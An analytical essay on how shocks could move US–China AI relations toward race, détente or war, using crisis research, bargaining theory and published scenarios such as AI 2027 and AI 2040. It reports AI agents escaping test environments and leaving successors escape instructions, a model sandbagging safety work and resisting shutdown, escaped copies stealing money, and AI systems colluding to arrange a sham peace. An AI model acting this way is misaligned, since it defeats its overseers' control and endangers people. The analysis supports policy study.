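# How crises could move US–China AI relations between race, détente and conflict

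## What is a crisis, and how could one change relations between rivals?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats the other as its main competitor in AI. Their dealings over AI cover trade in advanced chips, accusations of spying and copying, military uses, and occasional talks about safety. Many writers assume that a sudden event will change these relations, such as a theft, an accident, a clash at sea, or an unexpected breakthrough. Political scientists call such moments "crises" and have studied them for decades, mostly in connection with war. Their work is relevant to whether such a shock would more likely lead the two countries to an agreement or to fighting.

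### Race, détente and conflict

Relations could be in one of three states. In a race, each power speeds up AI development mainly to stay ahead of the other. In détente, a term used for the easing of US–Soviet tensions in the 1970s, the two remain rivals but accept some agreed limits, or regular contact, to lower the danger. In conflict, they attack each other's forces, territory or infrastructure. A crippling cyberattack on a data centre would count as conflict even if no troops were involved. These states can overlap, since two governments can race while keeping an emergency line open. The main thing to watch in any crisis is which way relations move afterwards.

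American officials openly talk of a race. In a clip on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its history in 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Under President Biden, many in Washington came to believe that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any mental task a person can, would gain lasting dominance, and from October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Trump administration defines victory more as getting the world to run on American technology. Beijing's plans focus more on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices to lift the economy,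 and the chip restrictions have given it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Observers disagree about how far this amounts to a race. Transformer argues that AI companies oversold the idea for their own benefit, while R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke on the Brookings podcast, thinks that racing is, if anything, more ingrained in China's politics than in America's. In a crisis, though, leaders act on their beliefs about the contest, even if those beliefs are wrong.

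### What counts as a crisis

The standard definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project, which scholars have run since 1975. A state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive three things at once: a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*). Basic values include a country's survival, territory, political system and influence. An international crisis begins when the first state perceives all three conditions and ends when the last state no longer does. The project's current dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021.

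Every part of this definition depends on what leaders perceive. The project's researchers date the start of a crisis by searching leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches for when those leaders first perceived it. One government can therefore be in a crisis while its adversary is not, and ICB researchers have counted 109 such cases from 1918 to 1994. The definition does not require surprise, although an influential earlier one by the political scientist Charles Hermann did. A president whose advisers had warned for years that China would steal a leading AI model could still be in a crisis when it happened.

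The third condition, a raised chance of fighting, is the hardest to meet. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) collects 86 cases from 1918 to 2015 in which leaders saw a threat and a deadline but no heightened risk of hostilities. One is the Hainan Island incident of April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and China held the American crew for eleven days. If that falls short of a crisis, so would many of the AI shocks that people worry about. Such shocks can still change relations abruptly, so they are worth studying alongside full crises.

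A slow trend differs from a crisis because it doesn't force a decision on any particular day. Chinese models gradually catching up with American ones, for example, may matter more in the end than any single event. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for public health, where problems usually reach governments as an accumulation of indicators. They also concede that the distinction isn't sharp, since indicators that accumulate fast enough, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, can affect a government much as a sudden disaster does. Iakhnis and James also had difficulty separating the two. They left out a Sino-Soviet border dispute of December 1963, in which 100,000 refugees had crossed from China into the Soviet Union, because it merely added to a long-standing quarrel and threatened neither side's basic values, yet their list of near crises includes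 one over Xinjiang refugees that began in September 1963.

An incident, however alarming, is not a crisis unless top leaders see it as a threat with a deadline. They ignore some incidents and leave others to junior officials. In July 2026 there was an intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about red flags that had preceded it, including an AI agent that had left future versions of itself instructions for escaping the company's systems. That letter came from state officials, not from a head of government who feared war.

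### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the event that starts a crisis or, more loosely, an abrupt change in relations. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2001*, sort triggers into nine types, which run from verbal threats and embargoes to outright attack. Four kinds matter most for AI:

- Espionage revelations, in which one government learns what the other has been stealing or watching. The Soviet Union's downing of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 exposed one such operation; an AI version would be the discovery that China had copied an American model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are all a thief needs to run it.
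- AI warning shots, meaning harmful but survivable incidents that show a larger danger is possible. An AI system that knocked out a regional power grid for some days before engineers contained it would qualify.
- Military incidents, such as the Chinese ambush of Soviet troops on the Ussuri River in March 1969.
- Capability surprises, in which a government suddenly discovers that a rival, or a single company, has a much stronger system than it believed. The release of the R1 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 was a mild one for Washington.

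Warning shots fit the older scheme worst. Brecher and Wilkenfeld attribute each crisis to a state, several states, a non-state group such as a rebel army, or causes inside the country. An AI system that has slipped its operators' control does not fit clearly into any of these categories. Governments also have not settled when such an event stops being a domestic matter. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for moving an AI incident from national handling to international coordination.

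### Five routes from a shock to a change of policy

An event changes policy only by affecting people, and it can do so in at least five ways. A single event may work in several of these ways at once, and each can lead to cooperation or escalation.

The simplest way a crisis can change relations between rivals is by teaching leaders something new about the danger or about the rival's strength. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that advocates halting the development of more powerful AI, argues that an event must lie well outside what observers had considered plausible, or they will write it off as bad luck. The effect also depends on what leaders learn. Proof that an advanced system can escape its operators is bad news for both governments and gives each a reason to talk to the other. Proof that AI wins battles could instead make a country more determined to lead. The essay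 cites the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers find targets and reportedly became five times faster at it with the addition of language models. It predicts that if a rival matched that, Americans would want to lead all the more. New information can also reduce the pressure to race, as when a government finds that its rival is weaker than it had feared.

Fear is harder to document because historians can seldom separate it from cool calculation in the record. Claims about its effects therefore deserve some caution. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's classic 1977 book on bargaining in crises made fear part of the definition of a crisis, in which the chance of war must seem high enough to cause "feelings of fear and tension to an uncomfortable degree" (quoted in Brecher and Wilkenfeld, *Crises in World Politics*, 1982). A leader who has spent a week expecting a war may come out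 determined never to repeat the experience, which is the usual reading of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But a frightened leader with little time may also decide that waiting is the most dangerous course and order an attack.

Shocks also affect governments through public opinion. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". But according to the forum essay *Warning shots*, Americans who had paid only vague attention to earlier Soviet advances, including the hydrogen bomb, were awed and frightened by a satellite overhead. Funding for American research surged, and public opinion pushed the country towards a race. An AI disaster could instead make limits popular by turning people against the technology, though much depends on whom they blame. *Warning shots for AI existential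 risk* predicts that if an adversary used AI to attack a country's infrastructure, the public would be angry mostly at the adversary and much less at AI. The kind of worry people voice may also matter. Research summarised by Signé (2026) in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the US Congress when people were discussing the economy, but not when they were discussing ethics.

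The fourth route is for a crisis to create an opening for proposals that somebody has already drafted. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that political systems have three largely separate streams: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window", a short period in which measures that were politically impossible can pass. Kingdon called the advocates who prepare plans for such moments policy entrepreneurs. A crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, known as a "focusing event", can open a window.

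Thomas Birkland, who has studied oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents, found Kingdon's idea of a focusing event too loose and defined it more tightly. In the definition that DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, harms a definable place or group or reveals possible harm to it, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Such events are called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will focus. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but rarely change the law, because the subject is so divisive that each camp fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Some AI incidents that could trigger a crisis would not meet the definition. For example, if intelligence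 agencies discovered a theft of model weights and told only a few officials, there would be no public event that anyone could use to push for a change in policy.

An open policy window favours proposals that are already prepared and look easy to carry out. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that it showed President Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", an executive order on AI that Trump had revoked on the day of the release. Sacks was using R1 as a new argument for a policy he already supported. Draft rules for joint testing or an emergency line could benefit from a shock in the same way, but they start at a disadvantage because a deal needs windows to open in Washington and Beijing at roughly the same time, while either government can speed up a race alone. Kingdon also based his theory on American politics, and it is unclear how well it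 describes Beijing, where a small leadership makes decisions largely out of public view.

Finally, a shock can change who would win a fight. Stolen weights may suddenly close a gap between the rivals, or a breakthrough may open one. Brecher and Wilkenfeld count the prospect of declining power among the threats that can put a state in crisis, and Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, explains why such shifts are hard to bargain over. Even when neither side is bluffing, a concession made today cannot guarantee cooperation after the balance of power shifts. A government that expects to be weaker next year may therefore consider a preventive attack, striking now while its odds are better. The same expectation can also lead it to negotiate now, while its bargaining position is strongest, provided it believes that the other side will keep the agreement after pulling ahead.

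## How do published AI scenarios use crises as turning points?

The fear of being weaker next year drives the plots of several published scenarios about advanced AI. A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold, usually told month by month or year by year. Authors offer them as forecasts, warnings or advice. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Millions of people read its first scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. Writers of these stories have to move Washington and Beijing from today's rivalry into some other state, and they usually use a crisis to do it. The stories therefore contain theories about what crises do, although the writers seldom state them.

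### A stolen model and a leaked memo

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on trends in computing, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers as a story unfolds. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so a small lead can quickly become a large one.

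In AI 2027, China is short of computing power in mid-2026, with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant capacity, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader, who had distrusted software companies, nationalises AI research and starts gathering chips at a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security, so they must either steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

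In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the model's weights file from each, finishing in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's AI monitors detects the unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House about the theft, which shows unmistakable signs of a state operation.

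The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious damage because 40% of China's AI computing is now in the secure site, cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The episode changes only the pace of the race, even though it looks like a full foreign policy crisis. DeepCent starts using the stolen model, and in March the story moves to OpenBrain's technical breakthroughs without explaining how the two militaries stood down.

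By August the White House understands that AI systems now do most of the research. Officials ask the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather widen its lead. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China is only two months behind but expects the gap to grow, because its AI systems speed up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for America's. It therefore has good reason to want a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

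The main turning point comes that autumn, when researchers at OpenBrain find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety research tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, joined by China, Russia, India and Israel. The US government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using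 Agent-4.

At this point *AI 2027* splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is close behind. In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. He fears that America will soon be able to topple his government, and his own experts have frightened him about misaligned AI. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while he is winning. Both countries then build up their arms, as each one's AI systems alarm its military about the other's weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor that is meant to want both nations to flourish. The deal is a sham because the American and Chinese systems have struck a bargain between themselves and the successor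 serves their goals. AI goes on to kill everyone.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to a weaker model. The government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project eventually builds a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. It obeys a small committee of officials and company leaders. By then China's AI is also superintelligent, but it is misaligned and weaker than the American one, and the United States offers it a share of the resources of deep space in return for its cooperation. Alarm over the leak does not lead the two governments to an agreement of their own in either ending.

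The authors conclude from this story that a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". They reason that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals will see this coming and press for a deal. If they can't get one, they may fight rather than submit, perhaps by launching a preventive attack. The argument doesn't depend on a crisis, because the widening gap forces the choice. A theft or leak mostly affects when leaders notice the gap. The race ending doesn't follow this argument very closely, since China asks for a deal, is turned down, and then neither attacks nor gives in for more than a year.

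### How the deal of 2029 comes about

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which Washington and Beijing do reach an agreement. *AI 2040* sets out what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. The group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, 80,000 Hours reports. The plan's adoption is a recommendation, but the effects that follow from it are the group's real predictions.

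The run-up to the deal contains several shocks but no single decisive crisis. A post on SmarterX's company blog describes a weak transparency law in 2027 and an election in 2028 in which AI is the dominant issue. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the earlier scenario and contributed some passages to this one, writes that several "Mythos moments" convince American officials that they are losing control of events. The phrase alludes to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. But the officials' analysts keep insisting that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. A president whom Alexander describes as a wise statesman then proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts.

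A crisis in the strict sense plays almost no part in this account. Nobody mobilises an army or issues an ultimatum. The shocks raise American officials' estimate of the danger, but the officials first conclude that they must keep going. The president has to turn their alarm into an offer, and the scenario assumes that he will. Alexander writes that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably.

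*AI 2040 Plan A* devotes more attention to why China would agree. In the scenario, China's leaders share the American worries about speed, social disruption and human extinction. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and will widen it because it has more computing power. The summary infers that a treaty would be harder to get if America lost that lead.

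China has much the same motives in the group's earlier story, where it is also behind, expects to fall further behind, and fears AI that nobody controls. In that story, China offers concessions in 2027 and the American president refuses them, whereas in the later one an American president makes the offer himself in 2029. The two scenarios therefore differ mainly in how the US responds to its fear and uses its lead, and the type of shock explains little of the difference.

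The agreement begins with both countries declaring their computing facilities and a temporary halt to new training runs everywhere. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish how they build their models but keeps the weights secret. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The authors think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the other 1.5% and trained a dangerous military AI on them, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that superintelligence would then arrive over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

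Such a deal has to be prepared before a crisis. Alexander estimates that the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that took an interest only after a disaster would have none to install. The deal also has to survive later shocks. He points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026.

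A collapse of the deal could leave the world worse off than if the two sides had never agreed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that a renewed race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous because the world would by then have far more computing power. Plan A addresses this risk by having America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would expect its rival to seize the sites, and would destroy its own chips first. This is called "mutually assured compute destruction". The safety of the whole arrangement depends on whether a government would really destroy its most valuable equipment during a crisis, which is uncertain.

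### An escape and another theft

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* is a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Two of its scenarios concern relations between the great powers, and each splits into two endings.

The turning point in "Diplomacy" is a warning shot that CFG calls the Nova incident, in which copies of an AI system escape and steal about $140,000. The sum is tiny, but the incident shows that software can escape and commit crimes. Governments respond by setting up a hotline to tell each other about serious AI incidents and by limiting the release of new models. These steps lead to a treaty requiring licences for advanced AI in one ending, but only to an unstable pause in the other.

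In "Arms race", as in *AI 2027*, the trigger is a theft of model weights and the first response is covert retaliation. A proposed pause fails because the two sides have no way to check each other's compliance. The scenario ends either in a war over Taiwan or in a nuclear standoff followed by an AI truce between the powers.

The two scenarios suggest that governments talk when an AI system commits the theft and retaliate when a rival state does. The truce complicates this pattern because the escalation itself leads to an agreement, as many people believe it did in the Cuban missile crisis. This route to détente is alarming because the same events could as easily have ended in the war over Taiwan. If the two governments couldn't verify a pause before the standoff, they would still need a new way to verify a truce afterwards, which fear alone would not provide.

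*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a more technical report on how inspections could work, also includes a warning-shot story alongside its proposals. Not every scenario includes a shock, though. In "The Plateau", another of CFG's futures, a shortage of training data slows progress, American investment stalls, and smaller, cheaper models spread widely.

| Scenario | Trigger | First response | What follows | Resulting state |
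|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2 | Failed US cyberattacks; both sides move forces around Taiwan | China uses the stolen model; America tightens security | Faster race |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leaked memo about a misaligned model | Committee votes 6–4 to carry on | US rejects a pause; arms build-up | Race, then a sham peace that the AI systems arrange |
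| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same leak | OpenBrain shuts the model down | US merges its leading projects | American lead, then a bargain with China's AI |
| *AI 2040* (a recommendation) | Several alarming advances, none decisive | US president proposes joint regulation | China accepts; shared inspection of chips | Détente |
| CFG, "Diplomacy" | Escaped AI copies steal about $140,000 | Hotline and limits on releases | Licensing treaty or unstable pause | Détente, firm or fragile |
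| CFG, "Arms race" | Theft of model weights | Covert retaliation | Pause proposal fails for want of verification | War over Taiwan, or a nuclear standoff and then an AI truce |

### Convenient crises

Scenario writers choose how a crisis turns out. In *AI 2027*, a committee casts ten votes, and humanity would have had a chance of surviving if two members had changed their minds. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they returned to the same starting point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. That second ending went through several versions. The choice to include one disastrous ending and one hopeful one is not evidence of how likely either outcome is.

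Most of the support for AI 2027 as a forecast concerns technology. AI 2027 says that its account of 2025 and 2026 extends existing trends and that everything later is far less certain, which includes the theft and the leak, both set in 2027. Alexander credits the group with foreseeing the rapid spread of AI agents that write software, and praises Kokotajlo's earlier predictions for 2021 to 2025. This is a good reason to take the group's technical forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to trust its view of how a president would respond to a theft, which is a political question.

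Small changes to the premises can also produce a different crisis. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) retells the story with two changes. OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 may not accept being shut down. The paper calls it plausible that such a capable system would fight back. If it did, a vote to shut it down would start a new emergency, and there would no longer be a simple choice between racing and slowing down.

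The crises that produce agreements in these stories are also unusually easy for governments to act on. Nobody dies in the Nova incident, and any politician can understand a theft of $140,000. The cause is clear early enough for governments to respond together. The leak in *AI 2027* has none of these advantages, because the evidence consists of suspicious readings that specialists interpret differently and the committee can dismiss as false alarms.

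The Nova incident is still plausible, because real AI systems can do the sort of thing CFG imagined. According to 80,000 Hours, in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then searched for the answers to its test. CFG's bolder assumption is that two rival governments would interpret such an event in the same way and respond jointly.

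Quickly establishing who or what caused an incident doesn't bring cooperation by itself. The theft of Agent-2 is the most quickly attributed event in any of these stories, and the president responds with cyberattacks. Knowing the culprit helps the two sides cooperate if it is a machine that threatens both of them, but hardly at all if it is one of the two sides. A harder case would be an AI system that escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese hospitals from rented servers in a third country. Washington might sincerely call it an accident, while Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack disguised as one. Whether the incident led to a hotline or to retaliation could depend on what investigators found in the first few days and whether the other side believed them.

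A shock may frighten both governments without making either willing to accept the other's terms. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not resolve disputes over relative power. The two governments would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites with military links, and who gains most from a slowdown. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. This objection is stronger than the complaint that the plot is contrived.

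### Scenarios as tests of plans

Scenarios can be defended as a way to test plans. The AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny". An author takes a policy and tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If the author can't keep the story plausible, or the policy keeps causing unpleasant side effects, the policy is worse than it looked. The group compares this to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody can predict how a war would go. Governments also use scenarios to plan, and the British government has published its own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*.

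Critics of Plan A say that it confuses realistic prediction with aspiration and depends on unlikely events. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers the second criticism with "Not with that attitude", and tells anyone who thinks the plan is hopeless to work on an alternative. This is a fair reason to keep planning, but it doesn't make the opening of the story more likely.

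The defence works best for what happens after the opening. Readers can usefully ask whether inspectors could find hidden chips, how long a cheat would need, and what would happen to the data centres if the deal collapsed, and the answers don't depend on how the deal came about. But the scenario doesn't test the turning point itself, because it assumes a wise American president. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts this as a fair choice for a positive vision, but still asks how anyone would find and sustain the political will for such drastic changes. A theory of crises would have to explain that political will, which the scenario assumes. The defence is weaker still for *AI 2027*, which was an attempt to predict events, although it also described itself as only one of many possible futures.

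The scenarios better support a narrower lesson, that a shock will do little for cooperation unless the means of checking a deal already exist. In "Arms race" a pause fails because nobody can verify it, while the agreement in Plan A succeeds because somebody has worked out how to verify it. Alexander presents Plan A with this lesson in mind, and cites the economist Milton Friedman for much the same point that Kingdon made about policy windows.

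Kokotajlo now favours an approach that depends less on a single dramatic event. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress builds largely on American progress. A crisis would then have to change policy in only one country at first, and Beijing could see what Washington did before deciding whether to follow.

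## Why can the same shock lead to a deal or to an attack?

In *AI 2027*, China falls behind, asks for a treaty and is turned down. A real government in that position might keep asking, accept being behind, or attack. The bargaining theory of war, a political science theory of when countries choose to fight, helps explain why similar shocks can end so differently. It assumes that each government acts rationally and as a single actor, so it leaves out panic and domestic politics.

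### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be some way to divide the prize that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players who have $100 to divide. Each can fight at a cost of $20, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one player had a 70% chance of winning, a fight would be worth $50 to that player and $10 to the other, so both would still do better with any split that gave the stronger player between $50 and $90.

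Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. If both players feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have dismissed a boast, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

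AI rivals also have difficulty judging each other's capabilities. A company's strongest model may be one it hasn't released, and to prove that its model can break into enemy networks, a government might have to reveal how. The country that is behind gains from a halt, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, while the country ahead has a reason to play it down. Each will therefore tend to discount what the other says about safety.

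Better information can also make war more likely. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A shock that settles doubts about a rival could have the same effect.

### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

The other reason is that a country may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose one country, the leader, is ahead in AI and its lead will soon make it stronger militarily. The other, the laggard, can fight now or wait. The leader may promise to stay generous, but once it is stronger it will want better terms, and no court can enforce that promise. In Fearon's account, the laggard attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

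Simple algebra shows when that fear leads to war. Let S be the value of everything in dispute, p the leader's chance of winning a war today, and r the expected rise in that chance. War inflicts losses of c₁ on the leader and c₂ on the laggard.

- By fighting now, the laggard can expect (1 − p)S − c₂.
- If the laggard waits, the leader will be able to get (p + r)S − c₁ by fighting, so it will not keep a promise to accept less. The laggard can count on the remainder at most, which is (1 − p − r)S + c₁.
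- Fighting now is better for the laggard when rS is greater than c₁ + c₂.

The declining side prefers war now if the expected shift in power, multiplied by the stakes, is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war. This simplifies a condition Powell derived, in which bargaining fails when the shift is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

For example, suppose that the stakes are worth 100 and that the leader's chance of winning will soon rise from 50% to 80%:

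| | War costs each side 10 | War costs each side 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What the laggard expects from fighting now | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| What the leader could get by fighting later | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| The most the laggard can count on if it waits | 30 | 40 |
| The laggard's better choice | Attack | Wait |

The shift is worth 30, which is more than the joint costs of 20 in the first case but less than the 40 in the second. The attack in the first case is wasteful for both countries. If the leader could commit to giving the laggard 45 permanently, it would keep 55, and both would do better than the 40 each expects from war.

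The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the shift took many years, the leader could offer very good terms in the meantime, and the laggard might gain enough from those years to accept a worse deal later. The example assumes there is no time for this. A plan that stretches the arrival of superintelligence from one year to ten, as *AI 2040* proposes, would therefore reduce the temptation to attack even if the leader ended up just as strong.

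Fearon applies this logic to 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But he doubts that the fear of decline caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. It more probably made them willing to run a much larger risk. Preventive motives in an AI crisis might likewise make leaders careless about escalation they would otherwise avoid.

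An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the example with costs of 10 each, no division is stable if a country's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Powell points out that this too is a shift in power, because a country that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Cyberattacks that work only while the victim is unaware of a flaw could create this pressure to strike first.

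The leader can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals take some too, partly to remove the motive for a preventive war. Giving China access to American algorithms, as in *AI 2040*, would be similar. But the concession could itself change who would win a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell finds that such transfers are safer when each one changes the balance only slightly, which is an argument for handing over technology in stages.

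### A danger that both sides share

The example has so far left out the possibility that racing destroys everything for both countries, perhaps because nobody can control the winning AI. Suppose again that war costs each side 10, and that the leader does not expect an attack. It thinks its final share will match its 80% odds, so it expects 80 from the race. Its alternative is a freeze on AI development that inspectors can verify. This avoids the commitment problem because it stops the leader from growing stronger, so the laggard no longer has to trust the leader's promises.

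If the leader puts the chance of disaster at q, racing is worth 80 × (1 − q) to it. An even freeze gives each side 50, so the leader accepts only if it thinks q is above 37.5%. The laggard could offer to take a smaller share, but it would not go below the 40 it could expect from fighting now. With a 60–40 split, the leader accepts if it thinks q is above 25%. The laggard prefers either freeze even if it thinks racing is perfectly safe, because waiting would leave it with 30 at most.

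The percentages are based on invented numbers, so they don't show how much risk a real president would tolerate. The difference between the two countries depends less on those numbers, since it arises whenever the leading country expects to gain from the race at the laggard's expense. The laggard already wanted to stop, so a warning shot that convinces only the laggard does not resolve the disagreement between them.

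A capability surprise instead changes the expected shift in power. If Beijing discovered that an American company's model was far stronger than it had believed, Beijing would be more tempted to attack, while Washington, expecting to win, would be less willing to stop. If, on the other hand, Washington discovered that China had caught up for good, it could no longer expect much from its lead. With its odds stuck at 50%, the leader in the example would expect only 50 from racing, so even a small danger would make a freeze on equal terms the better choice.

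A theft of model weights could make an attack more or less likely. The thief has less reason to attack because it is no longer falling behind. But the victim may now expect to lose ground, and may want to act before the thief can use the weights. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* fit this pattern.

A warning shot can also lead to war if the two governments disagree about what it means. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war and the laggard would normally wait. If an alarming accident then convinces the laggard that racing has a 40% chance of ending in disaster, the value of waiting falls from at most 40 to at most 24. Fighting is still worth 30, which is now more than waiting, provided that an attack would really stop the race.

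If the leader draws the same conclusion from the accident as the laggard, racing is worth at most 48 to it, and it accepts an even freeze. If it dismisses the accident as a fluke, it still expects at least 60 from racing and refuses, which gives the laggard a reason to attack that it didn't have before. The accident and the laggard's reaction are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the leader is frightened too.

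### Deterring a race with sabotage

A country leading in AI would find racing less attractive if it expected an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and the expectation of sabotage should deter countries from trying. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically damaging data centres. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the proponents' argument that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do the same if America came close to superintelligence.

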